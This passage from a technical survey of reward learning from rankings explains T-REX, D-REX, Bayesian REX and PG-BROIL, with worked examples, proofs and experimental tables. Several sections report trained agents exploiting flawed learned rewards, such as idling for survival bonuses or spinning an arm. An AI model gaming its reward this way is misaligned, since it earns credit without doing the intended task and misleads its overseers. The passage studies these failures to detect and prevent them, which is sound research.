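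A calculation with two features, which isn't in the D-REX paper, shows how much this matters. Every reward is then a direction on a circle. A cut at a uniformly random angle eliminates a wrong direction only if it falls between that direction and the true one. If the two are $\theta$ degrees apart, this happens with probability $\theta/180$, so the wrong direction survives $k$ independent cuts with probability $(1 - \theta/180)^k$. Averaging over all angles gives the expected share that remains:

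$$\int_0^1 (1-u)^k \, du = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

| Random comparisons | Wrong rewards left, Corollary 1 | Wrong rewards left, two features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 33.3% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 4.8% |
| 99 | practically none | 1% |

Removing 99% takes 99 comparisons, not seven.

Corollary 1 is more accurate with many features, at least at first. The Atari network computes its reward from 64 numbers in its last layer. If we treat these as fixed features and make the same calculation in 64 dimensions, seven random cuts leave about 0.9% of the directions, close to the predicted 0.8%. Unfortunately this is worth very little. In 64 dimensions nearly every direction is almost at right angles to the true one, and after seven cuts a typical survivor is still 86 degrees away from it, where 90 degrees would mean no relation at all. After 66 independent cuts it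 is about 63 degrees away. (The network also has to learn the features themselves, which the half-space argument takes as given.)

Under a linear reward, T-REX's ranking of twelve demonstrations gives 66 pairs but at most 11 useful cuts. If C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A, so the third comparison rules out no further reward directions. The useful cuts can also be nearly parallel, in which case they rule out many of the same directions. In the walking example, two useful cuts would leave 25% of the directions by Corollary 1, but they actually leave 45%.

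D-REX has a similar problem. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random cuts is infeasible in practice and propose using noise to get varied ones, but each D-REX comparison is between a less random and a more random version of the same clone. If the feature counts moved in a straight line from the clone's to those of random play, every pair of noise levels would on average give the same cut, and half of all directions would remain however many runs D-REX made. Any variety in the cuts comes from curvature in that path and chance differences between runs.

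They also compare noise to a change in the rules of the environment, because Amin and Singh proved that a few demonstrations across suitably different environments can determine the reward. The comparison is loose because an expert who knew that half of all moves would be random would adapt. For instance, the expert might keep well away from a cliff, which would reveal how bad falling is. A clone does not adapt to the added noise and keeps walking along the edge.

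A learner that can choose its comparisons does better than one that gets them at random. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a paper on combining kinds of feedback, selects the pair of trajectories for which the worst-case answer leaves the smallest set of possible rewards. In a grid world with lava, Larian and colleagues found that two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Most comparisons therefore gave no information about the most important feature, and the learner learned more from emergency stops.

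### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Even infinitely many comparisons may not determine the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what each kind of data would leave undetermined if the learner had an infinite amount of it, without assuming that the reward is linear.

Suppose an agent can either take a guaranteed 4 or press a button that opens one of two doors with equal probability. The room behind the left door is worth 10 and the one behind the right door is worth 0. A good demonstrator presses the button, because the average is 5. But the demonstrator would do the same if the values of the rooms were swapped, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two cases. If somebody rewires the button so that it always opens the left door, the agent should press it in the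 first case and take the 4 in the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for rewards that can depend on where an action leads. Wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one, a reward learned from the demonstrator's policy can be wrong by any amount. Comparing two recordings, one for each door, solves the problem. This is probably the clearest case of a ranking containing information that a demonstration lacks.

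A judge's mistakes are informative because their frequency shows how far apart two returns are. If the mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, infinitely many comparisons between trajectories of any length determine the reward of every possible transition. (The equal-length snippets in T-REX still don't determine a constant added to every reward.) Comparisons between complete trajectories leave slightly more ambiguity about the reward, but it doesn't affect which policy is best. Both results fail for most other patterns of error.

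A judge who never errs provides only the order, which may not be enough to decide whether a risk is worth taking, as in Knox and colleagues' gamble. If the left room were worth 5, the order of the three outcomes would stay the same, but pressing the button would be a bad idea. T-REX's main experiments used error-free rankings. When actions have predictable results, the order is enough, because the best trajectory is the one ranked highest.

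Proposition 2 avoids the problem by assuming a ranking of *policies* by their average returns, which would place pressing the button above not pressing it. This is more information than T-REX is given, because T-REX learns from rankings of single attempts.

The demonstration shows that the button is worth pressing, and the ranking shows which door is the good one. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, if neither contains all the information in the other. In the experiments in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons narrowed down the reward further than demonstrations alone, and in fewer steps than comparisons alone. T-REX uses its demonstrations only as items to rank, so it doesn't use what the demonstrator's choices reveal, which may be sensible when the demonstrator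 is poor.

A ranking contains strictly less information than the true scores, yet learning from score differences can still work better in practice. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that have a numerical score for each of several answers to the same question. Fitting the differences between scores cancels any disturbance that affects all the answers to a question equally. For linear rewards, however, neither approach is always better, because differences can also be noisier than the scores. T-REX benefits less from this cancellation because the two snippets it compares generally come from different situations.

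### Small average errors, large losses

Theorem 1 requires the error to be small in every state, but training only makes it small on average over the states in the training data. The error in some states can be far larger than that average.

Suppose one state makes up a thousandth of the training data, and its true reward is 0 but its learned reward is 1. Everywhere else the true reward is 0.5 and the network has learned it perfectly. The average error is 0.001, which would be an excellent result on any test with similar data. But an agent trained on the learned reward goes to the one bad state and stays there if it can. With a discount factor of 0.99, its true return is then about 0 instead of 50.

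The three-line argument from Theorem 1 shows what is missing. Let $\bar e$ be the average error on the training data, and let $C_\pi$ be the *coverage coefficient* of a policy, the largest factor by which it visits any state more often than the data do. Replacing the worst error with the average one gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\bar e}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example, $C_{\hat\pi}$ is about 1,000, so an error of 0.001 gives a bound of about 100, which is the whole range of possible returns. The coefficient is infinite for a state that the data never contain.

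Bounds of this kind are now common in work on language models, where the policy chooses a response to a prompt. Lee and colleagues use coverage to turn their average errors into limits on lost reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) similarly bounds the loss from training on an imperfect reward, and notes that bounded rewards keep the error term bounded, while the coverage term can be arbitrarily large. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that a better training algorithm can't remove the problem. For any method of turning a reward model into a policy, there are cases where it must lose at least an amount that depends on the model's error and on how well the original policy covers good responses.

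T-REX and D-REX can't easily meet a coverage requirement, because an agent that plays much better than every demonstration will usually reach states that the demonstrations rarely or never contain. Its coverage coefficient is therefore large when it succeeds. The methods have to rely on the form of the reward function instead. If the true reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, the learner can correctly score states it has never seen, provided those features varied independently in the demonstrations. Nobody can guarantee that a deep network trained on screen images will score unseen states correctly, and only experiments can show whether the learned trend continues beyond the demonstrations.

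The number of environments matters for the same reason. Larian and colleagues prove that if two features never vary separately in one environment, unlimited feedback there can't determine their relative weight, though feedback from a second environment might. When they chose training environments and feedback to fill such gaps, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour in ten held-out grid worlds, while rewards learned from the same amount of feedback spread at random did not.

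### A counterexample with three actions

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, object that the T-REX loss can produce a badly wrong reward even when every comparison is true. Their example is a single choice between three actions with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two take the first with a small probability $\rho$ and the second otherwise, and a fourth always takes the third. Their average rewards are therefore 1, $\rho$, $\rho$ and 0.

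The learner hears that each of the first three demonstrators is better than the last. It has to choose rewards that are at least zero and add up to 1, and it scores each demonstrator by average reward. The loss is then

$$-2\log \sigma\big(\rho r_1 + (1-\rho) r_2 - r_3\big) - \log \sigma(r_1 - r_3),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. For small enough $\rho$, the minimum is at rewards of 0, 1 and 0. An agent trained on these takes the second action and earns nothing.

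We can check this with $\rho = 0.05$. The last column adds the two true comparisons that the example leaves out, namely that the first demonstrator is better than both of the middle ones.

| Rewards for the three actions | Loss, three comparisons | Loss, all five comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 (true) | 1.65 | 2.30 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1.35 | 3.90 |

With three comparisons, the wrong reward wins because two of them favour the second action and only one favours the first. This reward doesn't satisfy the ranking, since it scores the best and worst demonstrators equally. The cap on the total reward forces this trade-off. T-REX has no such cap and could reward the first two actions well above the third, but the three comparisons don't determine which of the two should have the higher reward.

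With all five comparisons, the true reward has the lowest loss of any reward the learner can choose. The example shows that leaving pairs out can mislead the learner, but not that a complete ranking misleads T-REX, which normally trains on every pair. On the simulated robots, D-REX drops pairs with similar noise levels, including those that compare its best runs with its second-best ones.

The example doesn't contradict Theorem 1 either. The largest reward error is 1 and there is only one step, so the theorem would require a shortfall of more than 2, which is impossible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues note that the D-REX theory guarantees that the agent improves on the demonstrator, not that it recovers the rewards that make the best policy optimal. Still, this agent doesn't improve on any of the four demonstrators. It earns 0, while they average 0.275.

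Their own method replaces the ranking with a declared limit on how far below the optimum each demonstrator can be, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. They prove that this can recover the right set even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task and no limit is too strict. In the three-action example, though, the declared limit for the first demonstrator is zero. That limit implies that the first action is optimal, which none of the comparisons does.

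It is also harder to measure how far a demonstrator is from perfect than to say which of two attempts went better. The method makes more sense when the demonstrators can't be ranked. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a language model on demonstrations from five demonstrators, each of whom used one arithmetic tool correctly and the others incorrectly. None was better than the rest, so T-REX would have had no ranking to learn from, but together they demonstrated the whole task.

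Declared limits also fail to rule out a constant reward, which satisfies all of them. This is the problem that rankings solve most easily. Kim and colleagues need extra conditions to exclude a constant reward, and they suggest, as one option, a set of comparisons that specify how much better one demonstrator is than another.

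## When the learned reward is wrong, and how to find out

A learned reward can rank every demonstration correctly and still be wrong about the task. Researchers call this problem *reward misidentification*, and it usually happens when some feature accompanies success without causing it. If better demonstrations always have more of that feature, it predicts the ranking as well as the real cause does. Policy training then exposes the error, because the agent looks for whatever behaviour earns the most learned reward, including behaviour that has plenty of the feature but fails at the task.

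### An irrelevant count in the walking example

The three walking attempts from the earlier example had 2, 4 and 5 units of progress and 3, 2 and 1 falls. Suppose the robot also has a loose arm, which swung 2, 4 and 6 times. The swings have nothing to do with how well it walks, but the higher-ranked attempts have more of them. If the learner starts from zero and takes the same gradient step as before, the weights become 0.3 for progress, −0.2 for falls and 0.4 for swings. Swings get the largest weight because their count differs most between the best attempt and the worst.

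Including swings lowers the loss after one step from 1.09 to 0.48, which is an improvement by the learner's own measure. Further training makes the reward worse, because the weights on progress, falls and swings slowly approach the ratio 1 : −1 : 2, which makes a swing worth twice as much as a unit of progress. More attempts of the same kind wouldn't help either, because swings would still predict the ranking.

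With the one-step weights, an attempt with 9 units of progress, no falls and 6 swings scores 5.1. A robot that stands still and swings its arm 40 times scores 16, so the reward gives an agent that discovers arm-swinging no incentive to walk.

One more comparison, ranking the standing, swinging robot below attempt A, would fix this. The weight on swings would then have to be less than a nineteenth of the weight on progress (assuming that falls don't earn reward). But a demonstrator who is trying to walk will never produce the standing, swinging attempt, so somebody has to think of it.

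### Accurate rewards and failing robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of this failure. Its main tasks use simulated robot arms. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

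They generated trajectories with D-REX's noise method, using six noise levels and a fully trained policy instead of a behaviour-cloned one. They then labelled every pair of trajectories by true return. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 trajectories gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 preferences. Another 60 trajectories gave 1,770 pairs for testing. The table shows results with the largest set, averaged over three training runs.

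| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | −47.2 | 248.4 |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher return to the failing policy than to the good one, so poor reinforcement learning can't explain these failures. On Reacher, the learned reward gave a return of 45.0 to the policy trained on it and 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward.

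The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, joint speed was slightly correlated with reward, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed. The agent then reached speeds much higher than any in the training data, so even with a small weight, speed outweighed everything else.

In the training data for Feeding, the robot nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The network misused a relevant feature, which is harder to spot than relying on an irrelevant one.

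On Feeding, success rose from 5.7% with the smallest preference set to 60.3% with the largest. On Reacher, the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7 as the number of preferences grew, even though test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%. Someone choosing between those two Reacher reward networks by test accuracy would have picked the worse one.

HalfCheetah was an exception because, with the largest set of preferences, the learned reward was correctly much higher for the good policy than for the one PPO found. The remaining problem was policy training. Tien and colleagues attribute the correct ranking to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a number the network receives directly. T-REX's success on HalfCheetah is therefore weak evidence that it would work on tasks where the network has to infer the relevant quantity.

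### Distractors, noisy labels and missing information

Tien and colleagues next varied the data to see what makes misidentification more likely. For Reacher, they removed inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds. The more of these distractors they removed, the better the trained policy became. This didn't help on Feeding, because the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the network needs. Distractors are harder to remove from an Atari reward network's input, because nobody can list which of the 28,224 pixel values matter.

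They also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge: one who errs as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, one who gives less weight to the early part of a trajectory, one who skips pairs in which both trajectories are bad, and one who mislabels a random 10% of pairs. Policy performance dropped sharply while test accuracy stayed high. With the Bradley-Terry judge and the judge who skips pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

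The Bradley-Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. The theoretical result that such mistakes are informative assumes unlimited data and a learner that can find the right reward. The harm from skipped pairs also suggests that comparisons between two bad attempts are worth having in T-REX.

To see where the noisy rewards went wrong, Tien and colleagues compared them with the true reward using EPIC, a distance measure that ignores differences that don't affect the best policy. In one Feeding test, the reward from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data than the reward from perfect labels was (0.136 against 0.165, where 0 means equivalent), but further away on the states that agents visited during policy training (0.164 against 0.130). A larger reward network also fit the training data better and the visited states worse.

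Missing information hurt performance the most. When the Feeding reward network had no information about what happened to the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate was 4%. With that information, the success rate in this comparison was 97.3%. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward network needed the information. Masking part of an Atari screen could also hide information that the reward network needs.

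Reward learning failed on Itch Scratching even with perfect labels, more data and only the relevant inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The inputs contained all the information needed to work this out, but the network didn't combine them correctly. Performance improved greatly once Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. The Breakout networks face a similar difficulty, because missing bricks are visible in any single frame, but the networks have to detect a brick breaking from changes in pixels.

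### Trying to separate the cause from its companions

Problems start when the agent leaves the training data, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising it for leaving. They trained a second network to tell training data from the agent's behaviour and subtracted a penalty based on its output from the reward. The agent learned to exploit that network too, and performance got worse.

Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new preferences during training, which had worked for Christiano and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, they sampled ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and updated both the policy and reward networks. The policies remained poor. They call this test preliminary, but it suggests that adding feedback during training wouldn't automatically fix a T-REX reward.

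Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds around misleading features. In three of them, the agent has to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water is a sign of success, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. The other three worlds change between training and testing. In one, most of the keys the agent should fetch are yellow during training but can be any colour during testing.

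Their remedy, IMPEC, focuses on choosing which recordings to rank. It keeps a ranked list and, at each step, picks the recording whose place in it should give the most information about the reward network's weights. A judge compares that recording with others already in the list until its place is clear, and IMPEC derives the remaining pairwise labels from the order. The result is a T-REX-style ranking of recordings chosen because the current network's predictions for them are uncertain.

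In a world with lava between the agent and the goal, IMPEC raised the average return over five runs from 8.70 to 17.65. It also cut the standard deviation from 12.83 to 1.97, because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. IMPEC did clearly better than the standard method on four tasks and about the same on the other two, though Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence isn't particularly strong. They also warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to wrong answers, which is plausible because one misplaced recording produces many wrong labels.

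A method can learn the right goal in one run and the wrong one in the next. T-REX's Atari scores are the best of three runs, so they could leave out runs that learned the wrong goal.

A judge can also say *why* one attempt is better. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, simulated a robot arm with a large and a small cube, where the preferred attempt always handles the large one. They kept the large cube the same colour within each task during training, then swapped the colours. The table shows how often a standard image-based reward network chose the right attempt.

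| Task | Same colours as in training | Colours swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so on the picking and pulling tasks the network had mostly learned to reward a colour. ReCouPLe turns a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the network's internal representation. It trains the network to predict each preference from the part of the trajectory's representation that lies along this direction, and discourages it from using the rest. When the network was trained on all four tasks together, accuracy after the swap was between 96% and 100%.

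The words alone can't have achieved this, because a network trained only on examples where the large cube is red could associate "larger" with redness. The four tasks helped because the large cube was red in two and blue in the other two. Training on all four without reasons already raised accuracy on the pulling task from 5.3% to 58.7%, and adding reasons raised it to 98%. With only two tasks, ReCouPLe reached 70.7% on the picking-up task.

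Another way to break a misleading link is to edit the scene. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns from recordings of a robot and from changes people make to its surroundings. An earlier method that used only the robot's movements couldn't learn features that depended on the information from those changes.

### Telling the learner that two attempts are equal

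*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyses the problem mathematically for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward network. For a model that is linear in fixed features, DPO's loss has the same form as T-REX's with a linear reward, so the reasoning applies to that case too.

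An irrelevant feature can gain weight because the preferred item has more of it on average, or because it varies together with a feature that matters. Both are true of the arm swings. Both effects depend on where the data come from, so more comparisons from the same source don't remove them.

Their remedy is to add *ties*, pairs that are equally good but differ in irrelevant ways. If $m$ is the gap between the two predicted returns, the loss for a tie is

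$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. This is lowest when $m = 0$. Take two walking attempts with the same progress and falls but 2 and 6 arm swings. With a weight of 0.4 on swings, the gap between them is 1.6, and one gradient step of size 0.1 on this tie lowers the weight to 0.27. A learner that already scored the two equally would gain nothing from the tie. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this fact to select ties with the largest predicted gaps, and they needed fewer of them than with random selection for a similar benefit.

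The summary *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* reports that the method also helped a small language model choose between hotels. In the training data, useful facts such as ratings were correlated with useless ones such as street numbers. When the test data removed or reversed that correlation, the model trained with ties did much better than one trained with ordinary DPO.

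T-REX doesn't use ties. Brown and colleagues dropped the undecided pairs from the Mechanical Turk experiment. Some of those pairs might have helped, although a worker can be undecided about two games that aren't equally good.

### Sampling many rewards instead of one

All these remedies need extra information from somebody. Another approach is to find out how much the reward function can vary while still fitting the existing ranking, and to distrust any policy whose value depends on which reward function is correct. T-REX returns a single reward function. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which produces thousands of reward functions that all fit the ranking reasonably well.

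Bayesian REX first trains an image network to turn each observation $s$ into 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$. Training combines T-REX's ranking loss with four tasks that need no ranking: reconstructing the image, predicting what comes next, estimating how much time separates two observations, and working out which action the demonstrator took between them. The last task requires the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX doesn't use. All four encourage the network to keep information whose importance might not be clear from twelve ranked games.

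Bayesian REX then freezes the network except for its last layer, so the reward is $w \cdot \phi(s)$ and only the 64 weights in $w$ remain uncertain. The predicted return of a whole demonstration is

$$\sum_{s \in \tau} w \cdot \phi(s) = w \cdot \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s).$$

The totals $\Phi_\tau$ are undiscounted feature counts. They don't depend on $w$, so the computer calculates them once for each demonstration and stores them. For any weights $w$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each ranked pair from these totals, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole set of preferences.

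To sample weights, the algorithm starts at a random $w$ of length 1, adds a little random noise, and rescales the result to length 1. If the new weights make the preferences more probable, it accepts them. Otherwise, it accepts them with a probability equal to the preferences' probability under the new weights divided by their probability under the current ones, and keeps the current weights if it rejects the new ones. Over many steps, this procedure, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, visits each region of weights in proportion to its probability given the ranking. For Atari, Brown and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000, and kept every twentieth sample after that.

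Earlier Bayesian IRL methods also sample reward functions, but they need reinforcement learning at every step. They score a proposed reward by how sensible the demonstrator's actions would be under it, which requires knowing the best achievable return from each state. On Atari, that means training a new agent for each proposal, which takes more than ten hours. At that rate, 100,000 proposals would take over a century. Bayesian REX only checks whether a proposed reward puts the recorded games in the right order. With twelve games and 64 features, this takes 768 multiplications and a few dozen comparisons per proposal. Running 100,000 proposals took about five minutes on a laptop.

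Brown and colleagues tested how this shortcut affects performance on 100 small random grid worlds, where both Bayesian REX and Bayesian IRL are feasible. With 20 ranked random attempts, Bayesian REX had an average loss of 0.006 compared with the best policy. Bayesian IRL had an average loss of 0.009 with 20 optimal demonstrations. With only two trajectories, the loss was 0.044 for Bayesian IRL but 1.779 for Bayesian REX, because two ranked attempts give just one comparison.

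### Atari scores

For each of five games, Brown and colleagues trained some PPO agents on the average of the sampled rewards and others on the single most probable sample. They used the same twelve ranked demonstrations as in the T-REX experiments.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Average reward | Most probable reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 |
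| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 390.7 | 393.1 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 487.7 | 135.0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 734.7 | 606.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the last two columns, but its separate evaluations of the trained agents agree with the order here.)

Bayesian REX beat T-REX on three games when using the average reward. The Beam Rider score is weak evidence of a better reward, because a survival bonus alone scored about as well in the D-REX experiments. The Breakout gain is stronger evidence, because a survival bonus alone scored far lower on that game.

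The source of the gain is less clear. Brown and colleagues found that PPO worked better with the raw reward than with T-REX's sigmoid, so they left the sigmoid out. Features trained with the ranking loss alone scored between 389 and 410 on Breakout, so the extra training tasks can't explain the improvement on that game. Features trained without the ranking loss failed completely on Enduro and did very badly on Beam Rider.

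### A lower bound on how well a policy does

Having many rewards is useful mainly because they can predict different returns for the same policy. To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues played 100 games with it, averaged its feature counts, and multiplied them by every sampled $w$ to get thousands of predicted returns. They took the fifth percentile as a lower bound, which the true return should exceed with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

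The arm-swinging robot shows how this can work. Each row below gives weights of length 1 that rank the three original attempts correctly.

| Weights (progress, falls, swings) | Attempt C | 9 progress, no falls, 6 swings | Standing still, 40 swings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.67, −0.33, 0.67 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| 0.80, −0.60, 0 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 0.86, −0.43, −0.29 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −11.4 |

Standing still scores 5.1 on average, which is better than attempt C. But its lowest score is −11.4, while the good walk scores at least 6.0 under all three reward functions. The ranking doesn't determine the value of a swing, and the spread in standing still's scores shows that they depend entirely on that value.

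Brown and colleagues tested this idea with a policy that does nothing. This policy can keep a game of Beam Rider, Breakout or Seaquest going almost indefinitely and collect a large survival bonus. They compared it with four policies from different stages of PPO training that used the true score as its reward. The table includes the best of these four for each game.

| Game and policy | True score | Average predicted return | Lower bound |
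| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider, PPO | 2,586.7 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, PPO | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, trained on most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Seaquest, PPO | 887.6 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest, does nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

The test worked very well on Beam Rider. The do-nothing policy's average was almost twice that of the best PPO policy, but its lower bound was far below that of the worst PPO policy. The do-nothing games lasted 99,994 steps, so small differences in the estimated value of an idle step added up to a very wide spread.

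The Breakout result shows a drawback of these bounds. The policy that scored 401 points had the lowest bound, while the policy that did nothing had a bound slightly above zero. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the sampled rewards gave very different values to play beyond that score. Brown and colleagues point out that the demonstrations are also consistent with a task in which the player should hit only the lower bricks. A wide spread therefore indicates that a policy behaves unlike the demonstrations, which can happen when it exploits the reward or when it plays much better than any of them.

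They resolved the Breakout case by adding one game from each of these two policies to the ranking, with the 401-point policy's game at the top and the do-nothing policy's game at the bottom. After they sampled again, the lower bounds were 289.1 for the 401-point policy and −13.5 for the do-nothing policy. This required two extra rankings from a judge who had watched both policies.

Game length also distorted the predictions for human play. One of the authors played Space Invaders in several styles, including hiding behind a barrier without shooting. Hiding scored no points but had a lower bound of 39.0, while a game that scored 315 had a lower bound of 25.9. Hiding had the higher bound because the player survived longer. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three highest-scoring styles ranked highest.

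### When every sampled reward shares the mistake

On Seaquest, the test did not detect the exploit. Doing nothing had a lower bound of 842.5, more than thirty times that of the best PPO policy. Nearly all the sampled rewards assigned positive value to idle steps, so they did not differ enough to reveal the problem. Adding one demonstration of doing nothing, ranked last, reduced the lower bound to −578.2. This fix, like the do-nothing runs in D-REX, depended on someone suspecting the exploit first.

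Agreement among the sampled rewards can also be misleading when a policy does play the game. Brown and colleagues compared 2,000-step stretches of Beam Rider from a policy trained on the true score and one trained on a Bayesian REX reward. The policy trained on the true score got 2,135 points and the Bayesian REX policy got 649, yet the lower bound was higher for the Bayesian REX policy, 38.1 against 19.5. PPO had optimised that policy for a reward from the same set of samples, so its high rating isn't independent evidence that it plays well.

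Bayesian REX cannot detect some errors, however many rewards it samples. If the frozen network gives two situations the same features, then $w \cdot \phi(s)$ is the same for both under every $w$. Suppose the features don't distinguish a submarine with a full oxygen tank from one that is about to run out. Every sampled reward function will then score the two equally, and the spread of predicted returns won't reflect the risk. More rankings won't help unless the network learns new features. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the preferences are accurate and the sampling has explored the possible weights properly. They leave detecting missing features to future work.

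Two simpler ways of measuring uncertainty didn't solve the problem either. An ensemble of five T-REX networks correctly gave a policy that does nothing a very low bound on Seaquest, but on Beam Rider it gave the best PPO policy a lower bound than the worst one. Dropout in the last layer, which randomly switches off weights, rated the do-nothing policy far too highly on Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest.

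### Training a policy that hedges

Bayesian REX evaluates policies after training, and its agents still maximise a single reward. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the uncertainty during training. Their method, PG-BROIL, looks for the policy that maximises

$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_w\left[J(\pi \mid w)\right] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left[J(\pi \mid w)\right],$$

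where $J(\pi \mid w)$ is the policy's expected return under weights $w$. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst cases. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it is the policy's average return under the 5% of sampled rewards that rate it lowest. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the agent cares about the average reward and how much about these worst cases.

At each update, PG-BROIL runs the current policy and scores the same trajectories under every sampled reward. It then gives extra weight to the rewards under which the policy does worst. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, each of those rewards counts six times as much as each of the others. This takes more computation than ordinary policy training but no more experience in the environment.

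Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on a simulated robot that should pick up trash and stay out of a grey border. The reward could depend on three features: picking up trash, being in the grey border, and being in the white area where the trash lies. A person supplied only three comparisons, and time in the white area correlated strongly with which attempts were preferred. An agent trained on the single best-fitting reward collected 2.6 pieces of trash per episode, since it could earn reward just by staying in the white area. An agent trained on Bayesian REX's average reward collected 1.6. The PG-BROIL agent collected 8.4 and almost never entered the border. Many of the sampled rewards penalised being in the white area, so staying there scored badly in the worst cases, while picking up trash scored well under nearly all of them.

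In another experiment, a robot arm learned from demonstrations that never entered a certain region of the table. In new layouts, that region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. Some of the sampled reward functions rewarded entering the region and others penalized it. Their average reward for entering was slightly positive, and the Bayesian REX agent spent 13.5 steps per episode there. The PG-BROIL agent spent 1.7 steps there and stayed on the target slightly longer.

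On the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points, and no other method averaged more than 1.7. The rewards used three hand-written features, such as whether the player had landed a punch, so the test didn't involve learning from images. For Boxing and the trash robot, Javed and colleagues report the value of $\lambda$ that worked best, but someone without the true reward would have no sure way to find it. They also found that training could become unstable when $\lambda$ was close to zero.

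PG-BROIL uses the same kind of reward samples as Bayesian REX, so it can't hedge against a mistake they all share. Its risk aversion may also conflict with beating the demonstrator. The Breakout policy that scored 401 points had a far worse lower bound than one that never released the ball. A strongly risk-averse agent trained on those samples might therefore avoid the upper rows of bricks until someone ranked a game that reached them.

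## Comparing whole videos: robot reward models since 2024

T-REX learns a reward function for one task. A kitchen robot may have hundreds of tasks, and someone would have to rank a new set of attempts for each. Researchers therefore want a single reward model that takes a camera video and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and gives a reward at every moment, even for tasks outside its training data. Many of these models learn from *progress labels* instead of comparisons between attempts. These labels rise steadily from 0 at the start of a successful video to 1 at the end.

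### Progress along a successful video

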